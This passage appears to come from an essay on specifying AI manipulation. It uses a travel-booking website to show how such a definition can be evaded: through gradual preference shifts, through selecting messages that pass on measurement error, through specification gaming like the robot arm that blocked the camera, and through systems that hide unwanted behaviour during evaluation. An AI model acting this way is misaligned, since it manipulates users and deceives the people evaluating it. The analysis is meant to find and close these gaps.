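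A system could also evade the definition by influencing someone gradually. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender can't make someone addicted in a single step, but might do so over many. Suppose the website spends a month showing a visitor articles about the thrill of last-minute travel, none of which affects whether she books that day. By the end, she would book with probability 0.50 even without the message about rooms. If the definition protects only the decision to book and the baseline is measured afresh each time, 0.50 becomes her starting point and the effect of the articles doesn't count as manipulation. Franklin and colleagues saw the same gap in a law that covers behaviour but not preferences.

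Measurement errors that would otherwise be harmless also become a problem when a system selects for them. Suppose the website tries 1,000 messages, and each one actually produces a change 0.10 larger than the reference deliberator's. If the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, about 48 of the messages will appear to be within 0.05 by chance. The system needs only one of them, so allowing for the typical error in a single estimate isn't enough.

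Engineers have seen similar behaviour in simpler systems. Franklin and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that people trained with feedback to pick up a ball. It learned instead to place its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it seemed to be holding the ball. Researchers call this specification gaming. The European Commission also warns of systems that learn to recognise an evaluation and suspend unwanted behaviour until it is over. A guarantee that relies on test results would be vulnerable to this, unlike a proof that covers everything a system can do.

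People writing a specification could close each gap as they found it, by applying the limit to every group separately, fixing the baseline at a visitor's first visit, or testing the chosen message again on new people. Each repair has a drawback. For instance, fixing the baseline would also attribute to the website a taste for travel that the visitor acquired from her friends, unless someone estimated how her preferences would have shifted without the website. Because the specification would keep changing, a company that claimed to comply would have to say which version it had used, and its users would need to know which gaps that version left open.
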